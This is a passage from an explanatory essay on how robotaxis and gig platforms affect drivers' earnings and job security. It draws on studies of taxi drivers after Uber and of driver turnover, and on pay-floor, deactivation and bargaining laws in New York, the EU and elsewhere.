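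These results are reassuring about gradual decline but are weaker evidence about collapse. Employment in the declining occupations ended up only about 18% to 33% lower than if it had grown as it did in comparable occupations, though broad job categories probably hide some of the fall. The lower earnings estimate, 2%, also comes from comparing people in similar occupations and industries, where the difference in decline was smaller. The study follows people who already had jobs in 1985, so it cannot show what happened to those who would have entered these occupations later.

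Sweden's strong unions and public retraining programmes may have kept losses down. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in less precise data from the United States, so Swedish institutions are probably not the whole explanation.

### Why mass layoffs cost workers more

People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs do much worse than the average Swede in a declining occupation. The standard American reference is a 1993 study of Pennsylvania by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. Long-serving workers who lost jobs at shrinking firms were still earning about 25% less than expected six years later.

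The main reason for the gap is that the studies count different people. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan counted only people who had lost a job after at least six years with the firm. Edin and colleagues counted everyone in the occupation, including people who never lost a job or who left for a better one. If a fifth of the workers in an occupation lose their jobs and each loses 20% of later earnings, and nobody else loses anything, the average loss is 4%. An average loss of 2% to 5% could therefore include some people who did as badly as the Pennsylvanians.

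Gradual decline also lets employers cut staff more gently. A firm that needs fewer typists each year can stop hiring and wait for people to retire. But when a factory closes, hundreds of people with similar skills look for work in the same town at once, and the shops that depended on their wages may be cutting jobs too.

Technological change increases the earnings workers lose after a layoff, even when it didn't cause the layoff. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. A draughtsman who never learned design software might keep his job for years because his employer knows his work. If the firm closes, other firms want the software skills, and he has to take a worse-paid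 job that uses the skills he already has.

Two other studies had similar findings. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that people who lost jobs in the Great Recession earned less mainly because their hourly pay fell. Leaving a high-paying employer explained only 11% of the loss in earnings. The rest seems to come largely from lost skills or from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well. *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024), a preliminary German study, found that losses after plant closures were larger for people whose occupations had changed most since they entered them.

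### What separated mild outcomes from severe ones

Operators' jobs disappeared overnight in each city, yet the next generation found other work. The weavers fared far worse, even though their decline lasted decades. A slow decline helps only if workers use the time to leave and newcomers stop arriving.

The clearest difference between these occupations was whether other employers wanted the same workers. When the telephone company stopped hiring young women, offices and restaurants were hiring them for work that dial equipment could not do. Weavers had no comparable alternative until the factories expanded in the 1820s. Even in the milder cases, losses were larger during recessions. Drivers would probably also fare worse if they lost trips during a slump.

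Control over entry to an occupation also mattered. AT&T decided how many operators it needed and hired no more than that. Dockworkers had a union that could negotiate who stayed and on what terms. Nobody limited the number of weavers, and because merchants paid by the piece, an extra weaver cost them little. Too many people ended up sharing the work, and pay fell for all of them. Taxi drivers faced a similar influx when Uber arrived, and ride-hailing platforms have mostly left entry open in the same way.

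Drivers have one advantage over the weavers, which is that most American platform workers use the apps to supplement a regular wage, so many can cut their hours without losing their main income. Those who drive full time and have borrowed to buy a car are more like the operators over 25, who had built their working lives around one job and were the most likely to stop working when that job disappeared.

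## Where displaced drivers can go, and how fast

Taxi drivers faced a similar shock when Uber arrived in American cities. The better-paid drivers mostly stayed and earned somewhat less. More of the low earners quit, and most of these additional leavers don't appear in records of any other work. Ride-hailing drivers come and go much faster than taxi drivers did, so robotaxis could take many of their trips without forcing anyone out, but only if fewer new drivers sign up.

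### Taxi drivers after Uber

In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham and colleagues followed people who were already self-employed in the American taxi and limousine industry in both 2009 and 2010. They linked these drivers' tax returns to employers' wage records up to 2016 to see whether those who stopped driving took other jobs. Because Uber reached cities in different years, they could compare drivers in cities with and without it. They also separated cities that capped the number of taxis from those that did not, and split drivers into two roughly equal groups, those earning above and below $12,000 a year after expenses.

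| Effect four years after Uber's arrival | Cities without a cap | Capped cities except New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low earners' chance of leaving in a given year** | +6.6 points | +4.4 points | +1.4 points |
| **High earners' chance of leaving in a given year** | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Yearly earnings of low earners who stayed** | −$636 | No change | +$915 |
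| **Yearly earnings of high earners who stayed** | −$1,195 (almost 7%) | −$412 | +$919 |

Uber's effect on leaving grew by about 1.7 percentage points with each year it operated in an uncapped city. If 14% of low earners would have left each year anyway, about 55 in every 100 would still have been driving after four years without Uber, compared with about 45 after four years with it.

Few of the drivers who left took other jobs, according to NBER's summary of the study. Among low earners, Uber raised the chance of leaving all recorded work about three quarters as much as it raised the chance of leaving driving, so roughly three of every four who quit because of Uber had no recorded work the following year. Some of them had probably retired, since 27% of the established drivers were 55 or older in 2011. The records also miss cash jobs and anyone who took in less than $1,000 from self-employment.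 These figures don't measure hardship, but they give little sign that drivers moved to better work.

The total income of drivers who stayed fell by about as much as their income from driving, so they did not make up the loss elsewhere. They may also have worked longer hours. Abraham and colleagues used drivers' expenses to estimate that drivers in uncapped cities drove about 80 more miles a week four years after Uber arrived. At the 24 miles per logged-in hour that Jacobs and colleagues found in California, that is more than three extra hours a week. The mileage estimate is crude because expenses also include the fees drivers pay to taxi companies and platforms. If it is even roughly right, hourly earnings fell by more than yearly earnings.

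Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) found a larger fall in taxi drivers' earnings, about 10%, in *Drivers of disruption*. Their 2017 working paper of the same title reported that employment in conventional taxi firms had, if anything, grown. They used a household survey, which could not follow the same drivers from year to year. Abraham and colleagues object that the survey's figures for all drivers mix established drivers with newcomers, while its figures for waged drivers leave out most of the trade. In 2010 the industry had about 42,000 waged drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones. The tax records are the better guide to what happened to people who were already driving. The survey may still be accurate for the waged minority, who spent less of their time with a passenger after Uber arrived, according to the Oxford Martin School (2017).

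Drivers in capped cities lost less, which is surprising because Uber drew in at least as many newcomers there. Taxis had been scarce in these cities, so Uber may have attracted passengers who had given up on finding one. Taxi owners may also have lowered the rent they charged drivers once they had trouble finding any, which would have shifted some of the loss to the owners.

New York capped taxis and also required ride-hailing drivers to take courses, pass an exam and have a medical, which slowed the entry of new drivers. But the estimate covers only New York, so anything else that raised drivers' earnings there would look like an effect of Uber. It also depends heavily on the model, and a more flexible version puts the gain for high earners at over $2,200 instead of $919.

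Robotaxis would probably be harder on drivers than Uber was, because taxi drivers could switch to Uber. Those who did still count as drivers in the tax data, and the number of self-employed people in the industry more than tripled between 2013 and 2016. A ride-hailing driver who loses trips to Waymo can't sign up to drive for Waymo, and the depots that service its cars need far fewer people than ride-hailing does.

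### Medallion owners lost capital as well as income

In many cities that capped the number of taxis, a taxi needed a medallion, which its owner could sell, lease or borrow against. Medallions were valuable because they were scarce, and Uber offered similar rides without them. *New Study Finds Uber Doesn't Put Taxi Drivers Out of Work* (Morris, 2017) calls the collapse in medallion values perhaps more convincing evidence of harm than the earnings figures. Quartz describes drivers who had borrowed against their medallions and ended up owing more than the medallions were worth.

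Studies of earnings mostly leave out this loss. Suppose a driver borrowed $500,000 for a medallion that is now worth $200,000. At 5% interest, the $300,000 shortfall costs the driver $15,000 a year. That is many times the $1,195 a year in earnings that high earners lost in uncapped cities. A driver who leased a taxi lost none of that capital, even if both drove the same hours for the same fares.

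Ride-hailing drivers have car loans instead. A car keeps some value outside the trade because other people can use it. If a driver owes $18,000 on a car now worth $13,000 after heavy mileage, selling it leaves $5,000 to repay. That is a lot for someone earning $12 an hour, but much less than many medallion owners faced.

### How turnover can absorb lost work

Most people who start driving for a platform soon stop. The JPMorgan Chase Institute studied payments to over 240,000 people from 42 platforms between 2012 and 2016. Of those who started on labour platforms such as Uber and TaskRabbit, 52% had stopped within 12 months. Fortune (2018) reported that, in Uber's own data, 77% of women and 65% of men had stopped driving within six months.

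These figures describe new starters, who leave faster than the workforce as a whole. *Chicago Ridehail Charts* (2026), an analysis of city trip records, is a better guide to overall turnover. It shows that over half of Chicago's drivers had been on the platform for a year or less. If the total number of drivers is roughly steady, more than half of the previous year's drivers must have left.

If robotaxis cut the number of drivers a city needs from 100,000 to 90,000, and 50,000 drivers leave each year, the city has room for 40,000 newcomers that year instead of the usual 50,000. No current driver has to be forced out. The loss falls on 10,000 people who would have started driving and now have to do something else.

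This works only if 10,000 people stay away. Platforms rarely limit sign-ups, so if 50,000 join as usual, 100,000 drivers share the work of 90,000 and each loses a tenth of their trips. Lower pay then has to discourage the extra 10,000. Hall and colleagues found that drivers' hours adjusted to fare changes within about two months, so the dip in pay could be short. It would last longer if the would-be drivers had no other work to turn to, as happened with hand-loom weavers.

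Counting drivers rather than hours also overstates how much turnover would cushion displacement, because full-time drivers supply most of the hours and probably leave less often. In the JPMorgan Chase Institute's data, 44% of platform workers in the lowest income group left within a year, compared with 60% in the highest. People without another job also stayed longer. The table splits the same 100,000 drivers into two groups and uses invented but plausible leaving rates.

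| | Drivers | Weekly hours each | Drivers who leave in a year | Weekly hours they take with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-time** | 30,000 | 40 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| **Occasional** | 70,000 | 10 | 44,000 | 440,000 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | – | 50,000 | 680,000 of 1,900,000 |

Half the drivers leave, but they account for only 36% of the hours. Their departures would still more than absorb a 10% loss of work. If robotaxis took half the work in a single year, however, drivers who wanted to stay would lose 270,000 hours a week, equal to the work of 6,750 full-time drivers, even if nobody new joined.

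Estimates of how many drivers work full time depend on whom researchers survey. The Pew Research Center (2021) found that 8% of American gig workers worked more than 30 hours in a typical week, but that figure covers every kind of gig work. In the UCLA Labor Center's *More than a Gig* (2018), a survey of Los Angeles drivers, almost half drove 35 hours or more a week. Surveys of drivers at work tend to find more full-timers because full-timers are on the road more often.

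Chicago's trip records suggest that the 36% may be too low. Drivers with a year or less on the platform also made over half of the trips, so recent joiners must do much of the heavy driving, and many full-time drivers apparently don't last long either. But the mean time on the platform there was 25 months, compared with a median of eight, so a minority have been driving for many years and have the most to lose if newcomers keep arriving.

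### How fast robotaxis might take trips

S&P Global expects robotaxis to make about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041, according to Quartz. A 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast, cited by Fortune (2026), put the share at about 8% in 2030, with the fleet growing from 1,500 cars in 2025 to 35,000. At a steady growth rate, that implied about 2,800 cars in 2026. Waymo alone had more than 3,700 by June, so the rollout is ahead of the forecast.

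Even if robotaxis' share started from zero in 2026, it would rise by only 2.5 percentage points a year until 2030 on S&P's path. Human drivers' share would then fall from 90% to 50% by 2041, or about 5% a year. Normal turnover could absorb either decline several times over. Total demand may also grow, and Uber expects its number of drivers and couriers to keep rising for several years.

Change is much faster in some places, such as the Bay Area, than the national average. The table applies the simple headcount to a city with 100,000 drivers.

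| One year in a city with 100,000 drivers | Drivers who leave anyway | Places robotaxis remove | Room for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S&P's national pace to 2030** | 50,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
| **Robotaxis on course to take half the trips in two years** | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| **The same rollout during a slump** | 20,000 | 25,000 | None, and 5,000 must go |

Displacement during a slump is the most worrying case. Drivers usually leave quickly because they find other work. That work would be scarcer then, so turnover would slow when drivers most needed to leave. People laid off elsewhere would also be signing up to drive.

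Robotaxis could spread faster than S&P expects if they become much cheaper. S&P projects that a robotaxi ride will eventually cost over 60% less than a single ride with a human driver, but a Waymo still costs more than an Uber. Costs have already fallen in China, where Huxiu reports that robotaxis in Guangzhou now earn enough to cover running costs and depreciation, which gives companies a reason to add more. A forecast that assumes steady national growth could miss a rapid expansion in a few large cities.

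### Driving as a fallback for people who lose other jobs

People who lose a job can drive for a ride-hailing service while they look for another. *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2015) describes this driving as a possible bridge to other work. Kayla Frawley, a single mother who drove for Lyft between jobs, writes in *The reality of gig driving in Denver* (2025) that she drove whenever she needed "immediate cash".

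Abraham and colleagues measured how often workers turned to driving after leaving an employer that shed at least 50 jobs and 30% of its staff in one quarter. Before Uber came to a city, these displaced workers were hardly more likely than others to start driving. One year after it arrived, losing a job raised the chance of becoming a driver by 23% of the average entry rate, and after four years by 79%.

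The percentages are large because so few people start driving in a given year. The average entry rate was about 6 in 10,000, so the 79% increase amounts to roughly 5 extra drivers for every 10,000 displaced workers. Displacement led far more people into other kinds of self-employment, about 70 extra per 10,000. The study leaves out people who drove only a little, and its data end in 2016, before ride-hailing nearly doubled in size by 2019. Even so, driving was probably a fallback for only a small share of Americans who lost their jobs.

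Ride-hailing seems to matter more in China as work for people who have lost their jobs. According to Huxiu, the China Research Center for New Forms of Employment surveyed more than 5,400 ride-hailing drivers in 13 provinces and found that 77% had started driving after losing a job and 62.8% were the only person in their family working. Huxiu gives no date for the survey and warns against applying its percentages to the whole country. The 77% is also a share of drivers, so it doesn't measure how many unemployed people take up driving. Still, it suggests that many of China's drivers have already been displaced once and have few good alternatives.

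In China, ride-hailing was already an overcrowded fallback before robotaxis became common. Shenzhen has declared its market saturated, and Guangzhou has warned that drivers are increasing faster than orders. In Wuhan, daily revenue per ride-hailing car declined over the first five months of 2026, even though Apollo Go's robotaxis were off the city's roads from April. Seasonal demand may explain part of the decline, but if robotaxis had been the main thing holding down drivers' revenue, it should have recovered somewhat once they were gone.

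If driving stops being an option, people who lose other jobs will no longer be able to turn to it for quick income. Someone who drives 25 hours a week at $12 an hour after costs makes $3,900 in three months. Without that money, they might have to run down their savings or take the first job offered, even if it doesn't suit their skills. The loss would be greatest for people who can't claim unemployment benefits or have used them up. More people may need this kind of income if AI reduces office hiring. Snow writes in *When everybody becomes a gig worker* that Americans are already turning to gig apps as ordinary hiring slows.

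Driving is less useful as a route to a better job. One delivery rider interviewed for The Conversation planned to leave the work off his CV, and a ride-hailing driver was "desperately looking for work". If there were less driving work to fall back on, people would therefore lose more in short-term cash than in career prospects.

### Who would find it hardest to move

Uber brought in drivers who were very different from the people already in the taxi trade, as Abraham and colleagues' records show.

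| | Established taxi and limousine drivers, 2011 | New drivers, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aged 55 or over** | 27% | 15% |
| **Born outside the United States** | 83% | 42% |
| **Women** | 6% | 25% |
| **Also had a wage job that year** | 16% | 75% |
| **Average yearly earnings from driving, after expenses** | $12,290 | $2,110 |

The typical driver who started in 2016 could stop driving and still have a wage from another job. Full-time drivers who have stayed for years are probably more like the 2011 group, although the records don't cover a long enough period to confirm this.

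Older drivers have fewer working years to recover the cost of learning a new trade, and among the telephone operators, the older ones fared worst. In China, age becomes an obstacle much earlier because many employers are reluctant to hire people over 35. The average driver in the survey was 39.8 years old.

Migrants often take up driving because it doesn't require perfect English or a locally recognised qualification, but many of the jobs a displaced driver might want require one or both. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) reports nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers in London and 105,000 private-hire drivers, a category that includes Uber drivers.

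American drivers also have little money to live on while they look for a new job, because they can't normally claim unemployment benefits for lost platform work. A driver who also works in a warehouse can usually claim if the warehouse lays her off, but not if she loses passengers to Waymo. Drivers still have car payments to make. In the Los Angeles survey, nearly one in five drivers already received public assistance, such as food stamps or subsidised medical care.

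This makes retraining difficult even when the course is free. A driver who keeps $12 an hour and works 40 hours a week gives up about $12,500 by studying full time for six months. Help with living costs could matter as much as the course. Huxiu's article proposes that robotaxi companies in China help pay for drivers' moves into new work and give them priority for jobs in dispatch, maintenance and remote assistance. It also calls for public assessments of how many jobs each rollout will replace.

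There is little evidence on how well retraining works for ride-hailing drivers. Even in Sweden, with its public programmes, Edin and colleagues found that time spent retraining accounted for only a small part of the working time people lost. A useful trial would offer some full-time drivers in a city with robotaxis both training and income support, then compare their earnings several years later with those of similar drivers who got neither.

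## Whether laws and unions can restore leverage

New York City's couriers now earn at least $22.13 an hour for time spent delivering, far more than they could have won by turning down orders individually. The apps responded by limiting who could log in and when, and making it harder for customers to tip. In Seattle, where a law raised pay per delivery but left the apps open to newcomers, regular couriers earned about as much as before.

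Besides setting a minimum rate, governments can make dismissal harder, give workers information or let them negotiate together. They can also restrict robotaxis, which leaves platforms more dependent on drivers.

### Pay floors and the cost of waiting

New York's pay floor for ride-hailing drivers took effect in February 2019. James Parrott and Michael Reich, who also estimated the pay of Seattle's drivers, proposed the formula. In its original form, it set the minimum for each trip:

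*minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilisation*

Utilisation here counts only time with a passenger in the car, and the city set it at 58% for the whole industry. Dividing by that rate raised the minimum pay for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip from $13.34 to $23.00, with the extra $9.66 covering time and miles without a passenger. At 50% utilisation, the minimum would be about $26.70.

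Hall and colleagues found that when fares rise, more people drive until longer waits between rides cancel the gain. New York's formula makes platforms pay for those waits, which gives them a reason to limit the number of drivers. Uber and Lyft did so by locking drivers out of their apps, first in 2019 and again in 2024.

Lockouts undermine the formula because time spent locked out doesn't count as waiting. A driver might be out for ten hours but able to log in for only eight. If he makes $30 an hour while logged in, he earns $24 an hour over the whole day, but the official figures still show $30. In 2025, the city's taxi commission restricted lockouts in the middle of a driver's shift.

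New York City's app couriers have an hourly pay floor. *Delivery Worker Study* (2022), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, proposed $23.82 an hour before tips, made up of $19.86 in base pay, $2.26 for expenses and $1.70 because couriers had no insurance for injuries at work. The department expected apps to respond by cutting idle time, so that couriers made 2.5 deliveries an hour instead of 1.6. At the proposed rate, this would lower courier pay per delivery from $14.89 to $9.53. The same number of deliveries would also take 36% fewer working hours, so some couriers would lose hours unless orders grew quickly.

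The city adopted a lower rate and began enforcing it in December 2023. In 2024 it reported that couriers' earnings had risen 64% in a year, while deliveries rose 8% and customers spent 10% more. The Economic Policy Institute cites these figures as evidence that the pay floor helped both sides, though they don't show how fast orders would have grown without it. But even the Chamber of Progress, a group backed by technology companies, found that courier earnings more than doubled without hurting the industry's revenue, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Tech Industry Group* (2026).

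The Chamber of Progress objects that the pay floor has undermined the flexible gig model, and it has a point. Lebowitz (2026) reports in *'Really Precarious'* that couriers used to log in whenever they liked, but the apps now schedule shifts. Uber Eats once had more than 27,000 people on its New York waiting list. The floor has brought couriers about $2 billion in extra pay, but only to people who could still get shifts. Someone who used to deliver for two hours after college classes may have lost the work altogether.

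Couriers also lost tips. Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping options to after delivery in the same week that enforcement of the pay floor began. DCWP's *Delivery App Report* attributes $550 million in lost pay to this change. The city then required apps to give customers the option to tip at least 10% at checkout, and in January 2026 a federal judge refused to block the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Doordash, Uber Fail to Stop NYC Law Requiring 10% Tip Prompt* (2026). Tips have since doubled. NYC CLC, the city's labour federation, reports that couriers are on course to receive an extra $184 million a year. DCWP's *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* had projected $390 million, so moving the tipping options may explain only part of the loss. Some customers probably tip less because they know couriers have a minimum wage.

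Some large apps and the intermediaries that supply them with couriers avoid minimum pay requirements altogether, according to *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026).

Seattle's pay floor, in force since January 2024, sets a minimum for each delivery based on minutes and miles. Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak compared couriers there with couriers elsewhere. They found that base pay per delivery rose, but tips fell and established couriers got fewer deliveries, so their monthly earnings barely changed. Couriers also spent more time idle, as Uber drivers did after fare increases. Seattle's platforms didn't have to pay for waiting time, so they had less reason than New York's to limit the number of couriers.

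California's pay floor covers even less. Peterson (2026), in *New York protects gig workers. California does not*, contrasts New York's rules with California's Proposition 22, a law that the gig companies promoted. Proposition 22 guarantees 120% of the minimum wage, but only for engaged time, so at 60% utilisation workers are guaranteed 72% of the minimum wage per logged-in hour. California also requires a payment per mile, which has to cover the cost of the car.

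### Protection against deactivation

Drivers can refuse bad trips more safely if platforms can't deactivate them without a good reason. New York's city council passed a law to protect ride-hailing drivers in this way in January 2026, overriding former mayor Eric Adams's veto. Under the law, which a court has blocked, platforms would have needed just cause or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a driver, and drivers could have appealed to the city or sued. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, reports that the law also required 14 days' notice, except for "egregious misconduct". Some drivers deactivated since 2019 might have got their accounts back.

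Judge Gregory Woods blocked the law a week before it was due to take effect in July, while the companies' lawsuits continue. He wrote that it would severely impair the companies' contracts to benefit a narrow class of drivers, which the Constitution does not allow without a broader public purpose. Unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

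A similar law for couriers is due to take effect in January 2027. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) lists its main requirements as 120 days' notice, a stated reason, lesser penalties before deactivation and an independent appeal. On 28 October, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop the law, and Amazon cited Woods's ruling.

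The companies' best argument is that having to justify each deactivation may make a platform too slow to remove unsafe drivers. In June 2026 Uber faced more than 3,500 lawsuits alleging sexual misconduct by drivers. Instacart also argues that even a brief explanation could reveal which customer complained. The exception for egregious misconduct partly addresses the concern about delay, though companies and drivers would disagree about what counts as egregious.

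Few workers are deactivated in any one year, but the risk adds up. Instacart says it deactivated about 5% of its New York workers in the past year, or roughly 600 people, and Amazon says it deactivated about 2.9%, or 2,100. At 5% a year, a worker has about a 14% chance of being deactivated within three years. Many deactivations may also be mistakes. In the Human Rights Watch survey of Texas platform workers, nearly a third had been deactivated at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers, though that is only around 20 people.

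Even if the courts uphold them, both laws will give workers only part of the security of an ordinary job. Apps can still lock couriers out temporarily without explaining why. A platform that wants fewer drivers can also send them fewer offers. The ride-hailing law's exception for economic reasons might have allowed Uber to close accounts because robotaxis had taken the trips.

### Information and the European directive

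The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and allows only a human to suspend or dismiss them. Drivers who know how they are judged can stop guessing which jobs they can safely refuse. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing the automated systems and provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise. Both work for Human Rights Watch, which supports the directive.

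The private channel may matter more for leverage than the explanations, because drivers rarely meet and a union has no easy way to reach them without it. Explanations are more useful to a union or regulator that can act on them than to a driver with six seconds to accept a job.

The directive's largest effect on pay could come from another rule, which presumes that workers are employees if a platform controls how they work, unless the company proves otherwise. Employees have a right to the minimum wage. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of their workers as self-employed. A survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they earned under €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the French minimum wage.

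Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions told Stawiska's outlet, EUobserver, that some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing protections.

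Courts and regulators have already enforced similar rights under older laws. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even when they were ill or on strike. That ruling matters for bargaining power because a strike is much harder to organise if everyone who joins gets worse shifts afterwards.

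Laws that make workers employees can also drive companies away. Deliveroo left Spain in 2021, the year the country made couriers employees, though its position there was already weak. Its competitor Glovo stayed and kept using self-employed couriers for several more years. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in unpaid contributions and fines.

In June 2026, government, employer and union delegates to the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with the United States and New Zealand among those opposed, according to HCAMag's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty*. The convention would require platforms to tell workers before hiring them how software will monitor them, and to involve humans in reviewing deactivations. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu note in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing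 Platform Workers* that delegates fought hard over these rules on automated management.

The ILO convention is weaker on dismissal than New York's laws. It bans deactivations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds but doesn't require platforms to have a good reason for other deactivations. Its commitment to collective bargaining is broader, because it also covers self-employed platform workers. The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it.

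### Bargaining rights in Massachusetts and California

American states can protect drivers from antitrust cases over collective bargaining by authorising the talks and supervising the result. Seattle tried to give drivers bargaining rights by city ordinance in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Washington state had not authorised the city to exempt drivers' pay talks from antitrust law.

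A law that Massachusetts voters approved in November 2024 avoids this problem. A union can represent all the state's ride-hailing drivers once a quarter of active drivers sign up. Active drivers are those who made more trips than the median driver over the previous six months, so occasional drivers don't count towards the threshold. If talks fail, an arbitrator can propose terms, which gives drivers a way to win better terms without a strike. The state has to approve the final agreement.

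California passed a similar law in October 2025, which gave bargaining rights to ride-hailing drivers but not to couriers. Uber and Lyft accepted it as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they have to buy, starting in January 2026.

By the end of 2025 neither law had produced a contract. Turnover slows organising. If half of drivers leave within a year, as in Chicago, many who sign up in January will be gone by December, and organisers have to replace them before making progress. Counting only busier drivers helps because they probably stay longer.

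A statewide contract could raise pay without putting any one platform at a disadvantage. But it would bind Uber and Lyft but not Waymo, which has no drivers to bargain with. If higher pay raises fares, some passengers will switch to a company outside the agreement.

### Limits on robotaxis

Drivers' groups have had more success keeping robotaxis out than bargaining over pay, at least in the north-eastern United States. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing robotaxi services in parts of the state outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed that every autonomous vehicle carry a human safety operator, and the Teamsters union backed the idea. Waymo hoped to open in Washington in 2026 but needed the city to change its rules first.

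London's drivers have a different route through Transport for London, which licenses black cabs and private-hire cars and hears regularly from their drivers. A 2024 national law lets the British government license automated passenger services, but those that resemble taxis also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

Requiring a human operator in each vehicle is close to a ban on robotaxis, because the company saves no wages and still has to buy the sensors and computers. California's legislature passed such a requirement for heavy driverless trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times.

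A fee is milder and raises money. In the earlier trip example, a robotaxi that cost $14 a trip pushed the driver's pay down from $11 to $9.50. A $3 fee would raise the robotaxi's cost to $17 and the driver's pay to $10.25, recovering half the driver's loss. Passengers would pay for some of this in higher fares.

Governments have already used fees to compensate the taxi trade for ride-hailing. Massachusetts introduced a charge of 20 cents a ride in 2016 and set aside 5 cents of it to help taxi businesses adapt. New South Wales in Australia charged A$1 a trip to fund payments that went mainly to taxi licence owners, not to people who drove under someone else's licence. A fund to compensate ride-hailing drivers for robotaxis would need a different test of eligibility, such as hours driven over several years, because these drivers have no licence with a market price.

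A fee of $1 on each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would raise $26 million a year. If a full-time driver makes 70 trips a week, those rides equal the work of about 7,100 drivers. If only half of the rides replaced trips by human drivers, the fee could pay around $7,300 a year for each full-time job lost. That would cover more than half of the income a driver would give up by retraining full time for six months.

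The industry argues that restricting driverless cars leads to more deaths. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. The company did the study itself and serious crashes are rare, but a gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from the method. The industry also has a strong argument about access, because some ride-hailing drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs. In 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber over its treatment of disabled passengers. The industry's argument about price is weaker for now, because a Waymo ride still costs more than an Uber.

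The safety evidence makes a permanent ban hard to defend. It is a weaker argument against a fee or a gradual rollout, which would slow the loss of work so that normal turnover could absorb more of it.

### Does a pay floor speed up replacement?

A pay floor stops the threat of a robotaxi from lowering drivers' pay, but it also makes a platform switch to robotaxis sooner as they get cheaper. The table continues the trip example, in which the driver's outside option is $8 and the platform owns the robotaxi.

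| Cost of a robotaxi trip | Driver's pay without a floor | Driver's pay with an $11 floor |
|---|---|---|
| **No robotaxi** | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| **$14** | $9.50 | $11.00 |
| **$12** | $9.00 | $11.00 |
| **$10** | $8.50 | Robotaxi takes the trip |
| **$7** | Robotaxi takes the trip | Robotaxi takes the trip |

If the robotaxi's cost starts at $14 and falls by 10% a year, the platform replaces the driver after a little over two years if the floor is in place and after a little over five years if it isn't. Until the driver is replaced, the floor raises their earnings per trip. So whether the floor is worth having depends partly on how quickly costs fall and how easily the driver can find other work that pays at least $8.

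American manufacturers bought more robots where minimum wages rose, which supports the argument that pay floors encourage automation. But a factory owner chooses directly between workers and robots. Waymo doesn't employ drivers, so a pay floor affects it only by raising the fares it competes against. Uber's choice is closer to the factory owner's because it can offer a trip to a driver or to a partner's robotaxi.

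The rollout so far gives little sign that pay floors attract robotaxis. Waymo opened early in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, none of which had a pay floor for drivers, while New York had a strict floor but no driverless service. Permits, weather and street layout probably explain this pattern better than pay does. Still, the pattern suggests that cities can't rely on low pay to keep robotaxis away.

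If robotaxis arrive, New York's formula could give platforms more reason to replace drivers. If robotaxis took enough trips to lower drivers' utilisation from 58% to 50%, the minimum for the trip in the first example would rise from $23.00 to about $26.70 once the city updated the formula. Platforms would then have even more reason to use robotaxis, which would lower utilisation again. They could avoid the increase by locking out more drivers, which would maintain hourly pay but reduce the hours available. A city could keep the minimum from rising this way by fixing the utilisation figure, but drivers' hourly pay would then fall as they spent more time waiting.

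### What the dockworkers had to trade

When dockworkers on the Pacific coast faced mechanization, they had much more leverage than gig workers have. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, covered every major port on the coast, and a strike could stop most of the cargo. The union also helped run the hiring halls that assigned workers to ships, so employers could not simply bring in replacements. Work rules limited how much cargo a crew could lift at once and set a minimum number of workers to handle it.

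Employers wanted to end those rules. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the union let them introduce machines and use smaller crews in return for about $29 million over five and a half years. Employers promised fully registered dockworkers that the new methods would not cause layoffs, and that they would be paid for at least 35 hours a week if machines reduced the work. Those who retired at 65 after 25 years received $7,920, and others could retire early with monthly payments.

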